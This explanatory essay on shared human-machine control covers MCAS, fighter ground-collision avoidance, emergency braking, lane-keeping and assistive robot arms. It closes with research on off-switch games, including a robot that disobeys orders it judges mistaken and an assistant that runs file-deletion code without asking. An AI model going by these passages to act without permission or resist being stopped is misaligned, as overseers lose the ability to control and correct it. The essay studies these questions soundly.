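On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently used the cutout switches too. The switches stopped MCAS but didn't reverse the nose-down trim it had already applied, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two short trim commands from the pilots about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the electric trim was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the tail again and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

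### What the pilots could see

A false sensor reading also set off other alarms. On both flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. On the Lion Air flight, the instruments showed that the plane was fairly level and moving fast, which contradicted the stall warning.

The cockpit had no alert to show that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. KNKT found that the software produced this alert only on planes with an optional display, which Lion Air hadn't bought. The flight manuals and pilot training didn't mention MCAS. Pilots could feel the nose getting heavier and see the trim wheel turn, but they had little chance of working out why.

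NTSB investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses reproduced only the tail movement and its effects, not the other alarms. Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, but the Lion Air crew took longer.

*Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (Satcom Guru, 2019) quotes an international panel's finding that Boeing had also wrongly assumed several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully correct each before the next. The article reports that Boeing assumed a false activation would move the trim by at most 0.6 units. The push after the Lion Air handover moved it by 2 units.

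In its review of the Boeing 737 MAX, FAA (2022) listed reliance on one sensor, repeated MCAS commands and MCAS's authority over the trim as separate safety issues. AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* describes how the redesign changed all three. Airlines also had to install the missing alert, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
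|---|---|---|
| Sensors behind an activation | One | Two |
| Repetition | Again after each pilot correction, while the reading stayed high | Once, until the reading falls below the threshold |
| Size | Repeated pushes could add up | Small enough for pilots to counter with the control column |
| Alert if the sensors disagree | Missing on planes without the optional display | Required |

If the two sensors disagree, the new software switches MCAS off. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that very little had to change to make a false activation harmless.

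Each MCAS movement took eight to ten seconds, although MCAS is often cited in arguments against abrupt overrides. A gentler start would not have solved any of the larger problems, which were that MCAS kept activating, that pilots couldn't see why, and that each activation left the plane harder to fly.

### Pulling up at the last instant

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) intervenes much more abruptly. When a fighter jet is about to hit the ground, the system takes control and pulls it up. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It began on the F-16 and expanded to the F-35 in 2019.

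Auto GCAS compares the jet's position and predicted path with a digital terrain map and starts the recovery "at the last instant", as AFRL puts it. According to Defence Blog, the system needs no action from the pilot, who may be distracted or unconscious, but the pilot can override it. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the fourth confirmed save, in which the system recovered the jet of a pilot who had passed out.

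Fighter pilots want an override to act late because they often fly low on purpose. Suppose a jet is losing height at 100 m/s and needs 150 metres to pull out. A system that waits until the last instant would act at 150 metres. With three seconds of margin, it would act at 450 metres and interrupt many deliberate low passes. Pilots might then switch it off.

The record is impressive, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Someone has to judge whether each jet would have crashed, although there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious. The number of saves also doesn't show how often the system acted without need. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of deaths in that aircraft.

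Auto GCAS has advantages that many shared-control systems lack. It doesn't have to infer the pilot's goal, because pilots almost never want to hit the ground. After the recovery, the jet is climbing away from danger and the pilot can resume control, whereas MCAS left pilots with a plane that was harder to fly. But an error in the jet's estimated position or in the map could still trigger a recovery in the wrong place.

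### Emergency braking on the road

Automatic emergency braking exposes ordinary drivers to abrupt overrides. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it to at least 95% of their US vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so. To meet the pledge, a system only has to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better.

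A 2024 federal rule would require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). The brakes must also engage automatically at up to 90 mph if a crash with another vehicle is imminent, or 45 mph for a pedestrian. Along with this override, the rule requires a forward collision alert to warn the driver (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

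The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote the rule, estimated it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The main carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. Its president had said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and do little for safety.

NHTSA proposes to move the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (NHTSA, 24 November 2026). In preliminary tests, 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal also sets out how to check that a system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver. A road safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency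 Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the postponement "an unnecessary delay".

NHTSA's administrator says emergency braking already "prevents countless crashes", but the agency is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. Without both kinds of data, it is hard to say how strict the rule should be.

High speeds make false activations harder to avoid. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² has to start braking for a stationary vehicle at least v/(2 × 8) seconds before it would otherwise hit, where v is its speed in m/s. That is 0.7 seconds at 25 mph and 1.7 seconds at 62 mph. A driver who can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² needs about 0.9 seconds to swerve two metres, whatever the speed. So at 25 mph the car can hold off braking until it is too late to steer around the obstacle, but at 62 mph it has to brake about 0.8 seconds before that point, when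 the driver may be just about to change lanes.

A system can be wrong quite often and still do more good than harm. By the break-even rule in the previous section, if avoiding a crash is worth 20 times the harm of a needless stop, braking has a net benefit when more than 1 in 21 activations is necessary. But the driver behind bears part of that harm. Drivers may also disable a system that helps them on average. Oh and colleagues note that some people switch off effective lane-keeping systems because the car bounces between the lane markings.

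### Are late, decisive overrides better?

Abrupt overrides are sometimes appropriate, as the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) shows. It takes no control away from an unconscious pilot, and a gentle correction a few metres above the ground would not prevent a crash.

Supporters of late overrides claim that late, rare and decisive action protects both safety and freedom. The racing study is weak evidence against this because its last-resort filter was late and decisive but not rare. The filter was active for almost a fifth of the session, as inexperienced drivers kept reaching the car's limits. Auto GCAS, by contrast, has saved 11 aircraft in more than a decade. Drivers might accept an abrupt override once a year much more readily than one every few seconds.

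A late threshold doesn't guarantee that overrides will be rare. Boeing intended MCAS for unusual conditions, but one bad sensor kept it active for most of a flight. Late action also leaves no room for error in the machine's model, as in the earlier wet-road example.

Whether people can see the reason for an override may matter as much as its timing. In a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, drivers who couldn't see the obstacle sometimes resisted when the machine took over, and hit it. A late override leaves no time to explain a hidden danger, so it works best if the driver can't easily block it, but that also makes a mistaken override more dangerous.

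Late overrides therefore suit dangers that nearly everyone wants to avoid and that the machine can detect reliably, especially if the device is easy to control afterwards. For people who often operate near the limit, the barrier filter seems better, since it was at least as safe in the racing study and drivers clearly preferred it.

### Separating size, timing and warning

An experiment could test these explanations separately. Since a late override can't be gentle and still prevent a crash, researchers would need three versions for a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s:

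| Override | Distance at which it starts | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Early and gentle | 50 m | 4 m/s² |
| Early and hard | 50 m | 8 m/s² |
| Late and hard | 25 m | 8 m/s² |

Comparing the two early versions would show the effect of the override's size, and comparing the two hard ones would show the effect of its timing. Running each version with and without a tone one second before the override would show the effect of a warning. Every participant should face the same number of emergencies, because the racing filters also differed in how often they acted.

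In the experiment, half the drivers could have a button to cancel overrides. Some overrides should be mistakes, since being able to cancel matters most when the machine is wrong. Fog could hide the obstacle in some trials, to test whether a warning helps more when drivers can't see why the car is braking. Researchers should record how drivers steer and brake in the seconds after each override, and what they say about it.

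The study would need more drivers than the racing study. With 29 drivers in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in ratings only if the difference were at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Having the same chance of detecting half a standard deviation would take about 63 drivers per group. Because crashes are rare, distinguishing a 2% crash rate from a 4% one would take more than 1,100 emergencies for each version. Fewer drivers would be needed if each tried several versions. The order would be random, because one bad surprise may affect how a driver responds to the next override.

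If drivers disliked the early, hard override as much as the late one, designers should focus on making corrections smaller. If a one-second tone removed most of the dislike, they could keep the late override and add a warning.

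## Trust, the feeling of control, and skill

Ratings of how much drivers dislike an override don't show whether they would leave the system switched on, or whether they should. Studies of shared control often merge four things that can vary separately:

| | Meaning | One way to measure it with the joystick arm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | What the person expects of the machine | Ask how often it will head for the right cup |
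| Reliance | What the person lets the machine do | Record how often they let go of the stick |
| Feeling of control | How far the arm seems to follow the person's commands | Ask for a rating after each reach |
| Preference | Which system the person would choose | Let them try both and pick one |

People may rely on a machine they barely trust because they can't steer unaided, or steer for themselves because they enjoy it, even if they trust the machine completely. In Javdani and colleagues' grasping study, people knew that expected-cost help made them faster, yet they leaned towards blending.

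Trust affects reliance. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, describe a model in which drivers are more likely to use a system if they trust it and it behaves as they expect. Each trip then changes what drivers expect on the next one.

### Trust that matches reliability

More trust is an improvement only if the machine is reliable enough. In the earlier example, where a correct takeover saves 4 seconds and a wrong one adds 20, the machine had to be right 83% of the time to break even. A person who always accepts help from a less reliable machine therefore loses time on average. But if the machine is right 95% of the time, always refusing its help makes each reach an average of 2.8 seconds longer than always accepting it.

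Knowing the machine's average reliability may not be enough to decide when to accept its help. The machine might be right 99% of the time when the cups stand apart but 60% of the time when one is behind the other. If three-quarters of reaches are of the first kind, the average is 89%. A person who knows only that average would accept help every time, including on the reaches where it does more harm than good.

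Both kinds of mismatch seem to occur on the road. In a survey covered by Reuters in *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026), transport specialists named drivers' misuse of assistance among the biggest risks. Hines (2026) reports in *New IAG study* that many Australian drivers switch off systems that reduce crashes.

### Less effort without more satisfaction

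In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) had ten people with spinal cord injuries use a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a manual mode, in which people moved and turned the gripper themselves, or an autonomous mode, in which they clicked on an object in a camera picture and the arm went to grasp it. An earlier paper on the same study, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues' *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, gives more detail.

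The study measured satisfaction with a questionnaire about how the arm affected people's sense of competence, adaptability and self-esteem. On a scale from −3 to 3, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the autonomous group 2.00, a difference that could easily be chance with ten people. No one chose a mode or compared the two, though Dragan and Srinivasa cite the study as evidence that users preferred to steer by hand. The autonomous mode took significantly less effort but did not make people more satisfied. In interviews, users said they could benefit from the autonomy but liked being in charge.

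People who needed more clicks were much less satisfied in the autonomous group (r = −0.90), but the link was weak and not significant in the manual group (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues concluded that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a machine's. This is plausible, but in groups this small, one unusual person could account for most of the difference between the two correlations.

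### Letting users set the help

If people value control differently, a designer could let each of them choose the arbitration rule. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, tried this with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. Their robot arm blended the two commands with a weight that rose with the machine's confidence c:

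α = θ₃ × (c − θ₁) / (θ₂ − θ₁), for c between θ₁ and θ₂

Help starts at confidence θ₁ and reaches its maximum, θ₃, at confidence θ₂. Users asked for "more" or "less" help and an operator changed these numbers, so users didn't have to know them. Suppose help starts at a confidence of 0.2 and reaches a maximum of 0.6 at a confidence of 0.7. At a confidence of 0.45, the amount of help, α, is 0.3. A request for "more" lowers θ₁ and θ₂ by 0.1 and raises θ₃ by 0.1, so α at the same confidence rises to 0.49. If the user then asked for "less", the next change would be half as large, which stops the setting from swinging back and forth.

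Everyone tried steering unaided and with three preset levels of help, then adjusted the help for about ten minutes. They did this for two tasks: reaching for an object to grasp it and reaching into a bowl with a spoon. In 7 of the 34 rounds, people were slower with the setting they chose than with the maximum help, which they had already tried. In 14 rounds, they switched joystick modes more often with their chosen setting than with the maximum help. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there were only three timed attempts per setting.

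The clearest result was that when people readjusted their settings for the second task, the injured users asked for more help on average, while the uninjured users asked for less, even though their performance got worse. Uninjured users may have wanted less help because they had more control to enjoy. If so, studies that recruit students will tend to underestimate how much help disabled users want, though four injured men are too few to establish this.

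Gopinath and colleagues point out that a setting may stop suiting a user who recovers or whose disease progresses. Users also can't account for failures they haven't seen, and someone who adjusts the help for ten minutes may never see the machine move toward the wrong object with high confidence.

### Why drivers switch lane-keeping off

Studies of lane-keeping systems have much larger samples. The table gives recent figures from Hines, ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), the British consumer group Which?, Cox and colleagues, and *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*.

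| Place and date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2026 | 2,024 drivers | 60% switch driver assistance off |
| Germany, 2026 | Over 500 truck drivers | 56% switch lane-keeping off |
| UK, 2025 | 1,584 car owners | 42% switch lane-keeping off at least sometimes |
| US, 2023 | 2,384 vehicles | Lane system off in 13% |
| US, 2016 | 983 vehicles | Lane system off in 49% |

The two kinds of figure measure different things. In the US, observers checked the settings of cars brought in for a service, while the surveys also count people who switch a system off occasionally. In Australia, 57% of drivers use the systems regularly, so at least 17% use them regularly and also switch them off at times.

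Some of that switching may be sensible. Which? notes that lane-keeping can go wrong on narrow roads and fail to allow for cyclists or parked cars. A driver who turns it off on a country lane and on again on the motorway may trust it about as much as it deserves. But drivers who leave it off everywhere lose a safety benefit. According to Hines, an analysis of 100,000 collisions found that lane-keeping reduced sideswipes by up to 40%.

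Annoyance seems to matter at least as much as doubts about safety. CarExpert reports that 69% of Australian drivers who had switched a system off called the systems annoying or distracting. ANCAP, which rates car safety in Australia and New Zealand, also hears from drivers who feel that the car is "taking over". *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems* compared such complaints with data from 655 tests of 28 vehicles. Systems that drew complaints tended to turn the wheel further and faster. Some needed more than 3.5 newton metres of torque to override. At the rim of a 38 cm wheel, that is about 18 newtons, nearly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water.

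Design changes may explain much of the improvement in the US. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) credits vibrating alerts, which annoy people less than beeps, and the replacement of off buttons with a setting in a menu. The share of cars with the system on ranged from 56% to 99% across manufacturers. Hiding the off switch increases reliance but not necessarily trust, so a high usage figure doesn't show that drivers trust the system.

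How a system responds to the driver's steering may also affect reliance. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners of cars that can steer themselves within a lane. Some of these systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, and others stop helping. Owners watched a video of their car overtaking a trailer that had been weaving between lanes. Those whose systems stay on were 48% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Most owners in both groups thought their system stayed on, so the difference probably comes from habit rather than knowledge. It may also reflect differences between the people who buy each brand, and the survey recorded only what owners said they would do.

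### Using trust to set authority

A designer could measure the person's trust and use it to set α. People should resist the machine less if it does less when they distrust it, and they should save effort if it does more when they trust it. Broad and colleagues reported in 2016 that adapting to trust lowered the effort of controlling a crane. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* describes a related rule that accounts for confidence in both the user's ability and the machine's prediction.

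Trust is hard to measure from behavior. *A Review of Shared Control in Automated Vehicles* (Sarabia, Marcano and colleagues) covered 20 driving studies and found that the driver's state, including drowsiness, distraction and grip strength, was the most common basis for adjusting authority, at 48%. A loose grip might mean that a driver trusts the machine or is falling asleep. The difference matters because sleepiness is a good reason for the machine to take more control, while trust alone is not.

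A trust-based rule may also deepen misplaced trust. Suppose the system uses a trust score T, between 0 and 1, as the machine's weight. After each movement, it multiplies T by 0.9, then adds 0.1 if the person made no correction. T therefore settles near the share of movements the person leaves uncorrected. If the machine is wrong 30% of the time and the person corrects every error, T settles at about 0.7.

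But people may pay less attention as the machine does more. If they catch only a fraction 1 − T of its errors, the share of movements they leave uncorrected is

1 − 0.3 × (1 − T) = 0.7 + 0.3T

This is greater than T whenever T is below 1, so the score tends to keep rising. The machine approaches full control while still making mistakes 30% of the time. People's attention may not fall this steeply in practice, but the example shows why a lack of corrections is poor evidence that a machine should have more authority.

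One remedy is to calculate two weights, one from trust and one from the machine's tested reliability, and use the smaller. Distrust can then reduce the machine's share, but trust can't raise it above what its reliability justifies. But users who distrust the machine lose useful help, perhaps including a warning about an obstacle they can't see.

### Showing which goal the machine has inferred

People can judge a machine better if they can see what it is trying to do. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot exaggerates its movement to show which goal it has inferred. If two cups are almost in line, heading straight for one looks much like heading for the other, so the robot swings out to one side. It scores each possible movement by

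legibility = log [P(movement | inferred goal) / P(movement | most similar rival goal)]

where P is how likely a person with that goal would be to move that way. If a movement has a probability of 0.25 for the left-hand cup and 0.24 for the right-hand one, its legibility is only 0.04. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, it is 1.1. The robot adds this score, multiplied by a weight, to a score for getting close to the goal, and chooses the movement with the highest total.

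The researchers first tested the method with 20 people, who steered a dot across a screen towards one of two neighbouring targets. Halfway through each trial, the screen froze and people answered questions about what the system had inferred. They rated the system after separate trials.

| | Ordinary help | Medium legibility | High legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the system had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
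| Correctly named the inferred target | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

People with ordinary help could tell which of two targets the system had inferred only about as well as by guessing, which would be right half the time. High legibility was the most intuitive setting, but some people found it too assertive and preferred the medium one.

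Fifteen people then used a real robotic arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible movement reduced their joystick input by 27% and raised the intuitiveness rating from 5.08 to 8.25, but reaches took 12% longer (11.1 seconds, up from 9.9).

The experiments didn't measure trust directly or test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. A clear movement towards the wrong box should help the person notice the error early. But the error would also be harder to correct in this system, because the machine's weight rises from 0.4 to as much as 0.8 as the machine grows more confident and nears the target. The researchers acknowledge this risk.

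### What help does to unaided skill

People can lose skill, or fail to develop it, if a machine does the difficult part for them. In the racing study, both groups that had used a filter slowed down once it was removed, though not significantly. In Kim and colleagues' study of people with spinal cord injuries, the manual group became much faster and needed fewer commands over the three weeks. By the end, they took about as long as the autonomous group, whose performance had mainly become more consistent. A single session would not have shown how far practice could close the gap between the groups.

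A machine's help can also teach people skills. Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, built a system called Z-COACH to train novices in a racing simulator. It compares how people drive with and without strong help to find the skill that improves most with it. The idea is that this skill is just beyond what they can do alone, so they are ready to learn it. During practice, the person fully controls the part of driving that uses that skill, such as the throttle, while the machine has 80% of the authority over everything else.

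Fifty people took part, and the last 30 were randomly assigned to five minutes of practice either alone or with this coaching. Everyone then drove unaided. The table shows how much they had changed since their first unaided laps.

| Average change | Practice alone | Z-COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 11 s faster | 29 s faster |
| Times the car crossed a lane line or left the track | 3.4 fewer | 33.5 fewer |
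| Share of laps completed within 3 minutes | Up 7 points | Up 28 points |

The groups differed statistically significantly in lap time and line crossings, but not in completed laps. Since the final laps came straight after practice, the study can't show how long the improvement lasted. Coaching could also feel unhelpful while it was working. One participant "didn't feel like I was better when doing it", but noticed an improvement afterwards. Designers who choose the highest-rated help might therefore reject the kind that teaches most.

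In the pendulum study by Kalinowska and colleagues, practice with a filter also reduced the errors people later made without it. Both systems left the person responsible for the movement they were learning. A system that completes the movement itself gives the person much less to practise.

A loss of skill matters more if the person will ever have to act alone. Someone with a permanent injury may reasonably prefer an arm that does most of the work every day. But a system that withdraws help when its confidence falls will return control in the most difficult situations, when the person may be badly out of practice. Drivers who have to take over from automation face the same problem.

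### Small samples and short sessions

Most of this research uses few participants. Of the 195 papers in the survey by Hagenow and colleagues, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually meant no formal user study. The rest had a median of 10. The most common measures were a workload questionnaire, tracking error, effort, success rate and time, none of which measures trust. The driving studies reviewed by Sarabia and colleagues averaged 15 participants, and 19 of the 20 used simulators.

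A study in which ten people each try two systems has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in ratings only if the average difference is about as large as its standard deviation. Preferences are even harder to establish. If 7 out of 10 people choose the same system, the true share who would choose it could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

Several studies with different devices found that saving people effort doesn't reliably make them more satisfied, so the evidence for this is fairly good. The evidence is much weaker on whether disabled users want more help than the students who often stand in for them, and on whether help damages skill. The lane-keeping figures come from thousands of drivers but mostly measure reliance.

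A better study would give the intended users an arm at home for several months and let them adjust the amount of help. Researchers could record reliance automatically. Each week, they could also ask about trust and the feeling of control, and have people complete a few reaches unaided. A comparison group would use the arm without help. If people chose more help as they gained experience, a preference for manual control in a short study might reflect unfamiliarity. If they kept choosing to steer even when help was faster, designers should treat control as something people value for its own sake. The unaided reaches would show whether skill declined and how quickly it returned with practice.

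Long studies are also the only practical way to see how rare mistakes affect trust. If a machine is wrong once in 100 reaches, a person who makes 30 reaches in one session has a 74% chance of seeing no mistakes. At 20 reaches a day, that person would see about 18 mistakes in three months. Researchers could then check whether people became more careful after each mistake, and whether they did so only in situations where the machine was unreliable.

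## Should an abler machine yield less?

As machines improve, designers have more reason to give them control, even where users would rather keep steering. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. Authority should go to whichever party makes better decisions.
2. At a growing number of tasks, that party is the machine.
3. At those tasks, the machine should therefore have more authority and yield less when a person disagrees.

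The argument works only if "better decisions" means the same thing throughout. A machine may be better at carrying out a task but worse at judging what the person wants from it. There may also be reasons to give someone authority besides the quality of their decisions, such as making a person answerable for the outcome.

### Skill and knowing what the person wants

Suppose someone who wants one of three pieces of food steers a fork and spears the right piece 60% of the time. A machine that never misses, but has no information about which piece the person wants, will serve the right one only a third of the time. If it can infer the right piece 90% of the time, it succeeds 90% of the time and beats the person. In general, the machine does better alone if

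(chance that it has the right goal) × (its skill) > (the person's skill)

Once the machine can spear food almost every time, further practice at spearing adds almost nothing, and its success depends on how well it infers which piece the person wants. But if the person chooses the piece and the machine spears it, they succeed nearly every time. Greater skill is therefore a good reason to give the machine more authority over the movement, but not over the choice of food.

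Medicine has a similar division. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that AI excels at diagnosis while doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. Unlike the diagnosis of a tumour, the decision to remove it may depend on how the patient weighs a longer life against months of recovery.

People can also be wrong about what would be good for them. Someone might steer towards a cup without realizing that the coffee in it is scalding. If the machine has that information, there is a reason for it to resist the command, even though the person knows best what they want to drink.

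### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine has an incentive to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth an average of

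0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

A perfect judge would allow every good action and stop every bad one, so waiting for that judge is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. A judge who errs 20% of the time stops a fifth of the good actions and allows a fifth of the bad ones, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4

This is still much better than acting at once, but the advantage disappears as the machine becomes more certain:

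| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 89% | 6.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.88 |

When 99% of the machine's actions are good, there are few bad ones to stop. Stopping them gains an average of 0.16, while wrongly stopping good ones loses an average of 1.98. The judge is as accurate as before, but would now have to err less than about 2% of the time to be worth waiting for.

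Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide, and that it gains if the action might be either good or bad. But they add that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that with a fallible person, the machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

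Making a machine more uncertain to keep it obedient can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but reduced its usefulness, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of −20, acting at 99% confidence would be worth −0.1, while waiting for the fallible judge would be worth 5.92. A machine that is good enough to pour coffee without permission may still need permission to give someone medicine. The machine's confidence also has to be calibrated, as with the break-even rule for takeovers.

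### When disobedience helps

The off-switch game leaves out how the machine learns what the person values. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns this from the person's orders and can then disobey an order that seems to be a mistake.

Suppose a person tells a robot arm to carry a full cup across a desk ten times. Nine times they send it around a laptop, which takes six seconds. Once, while talking to someone, they send it straight over the laptop, which takes four seconds. The robot infers from the other nine orders that the person wants to protect the laptop, so it disobeys this one and goes around the laptop, as the person would have wanted.

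Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on its best estimate of their preferences is never worse on average than following every order. It is better if the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve their own preferences. The potential gain is larger when the person makes more mistakes, but the robot takes longer to achieve it because that person's orders are less informative.

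The result can reverse if the model leaves out something the person cares about. In the desk example, suppose the robot's model of what people want includes quick delivery but not what the cup passes over. The robot will then treat the nine careful orders as mistakes and carry the cup over the laptop every time, so the person would be much better off with a robot that simply obeyed.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Designers who aren't sure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

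The researchers also propose a test for missing features. Their robot looks for the preferences that best explain the person's orders. Almost any single order makes sense under some set of preferences, so a robot that considers each order alone should nearly always agree with it. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing a feature. In the simulations, the robot obeyed its first ten orders while running the test, then kept obeying if it failed the test. Robots with missing features did better with the test than without it.

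Greater skill alone thus doesn't justify letting a machine disobey a person. Faster planning, for example, would only move the cup over the laptop sooner. Evidence that the machine's model covers what the person cares about would justify disobedience, but the machine's success rate on a task that someone else defined provides little such evidence.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

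The competence argument treats ability as a single scale, with one party above the other. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show why this can fail. In one example, an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. The assistant knows whether the code was written for the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

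| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the person's best policy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant should therefore sometimes act without permission, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its aim.

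However, if the assistant can tell the person which code it has, the person can approve only the two combinations that work, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one party can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without loss. So an abler machine could explain more instead of yielding less, at least when there is time and the person can understand the explanation.

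Partial improvements can do the opposite of what designers intend. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the person more information, or letting the machine send a short message, makes it optimal for the machine to ask less often. They don't know how common such cases are in practice.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case in which the machine's better knowledge is a reason to yield more. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. To the operator, a safe grasp is worth +430 on average and a hazardous one −840. The operator can't see the shelf bracket and gives a 30% chance of a hazard, so the grasp seems worth

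0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

The robot's sensors show that the bracket is about to give way. If the operator would respond to a request for permission by repeating the same calculation, they would approve the grasp. Asking also carries a penalty of 100, so the robot has no reason to do so, and the shelf collapses. If the robot and the operator both understand a request as a warning, the operator stops the grasp. A more skilful robot arm would not fix the failure, because it comes from how the operator would interpret the request.

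### Do people and AI decide better together?

In most experiments on human-AI decisions, the AI gives advice and the person makes the final choice. These studies show what happens when the less able party decides, although they don't involve two parties steering one device.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended on which was better. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better.

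Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. By October 2026, they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than without it. But in the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the example of choosing the food and spearing it, but the comparison can't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

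In most of the experiments, the person sees the AI's answer and decides whether to accept it, so no formula combines the two judgments. The losses therefore need not contradict the formula for blending two noisy commands, in which even a much less accurate party improves the average. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments does produce gains of this kind.

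That decision gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a person 80% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree on 26% of questions, with the AI right on 18% and the person right on 8%. To beat the AI alone, the person has to settle more than 18/26, or 69%, of these disagreements correctly. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, the person has to settle more than 96% of them correctly.

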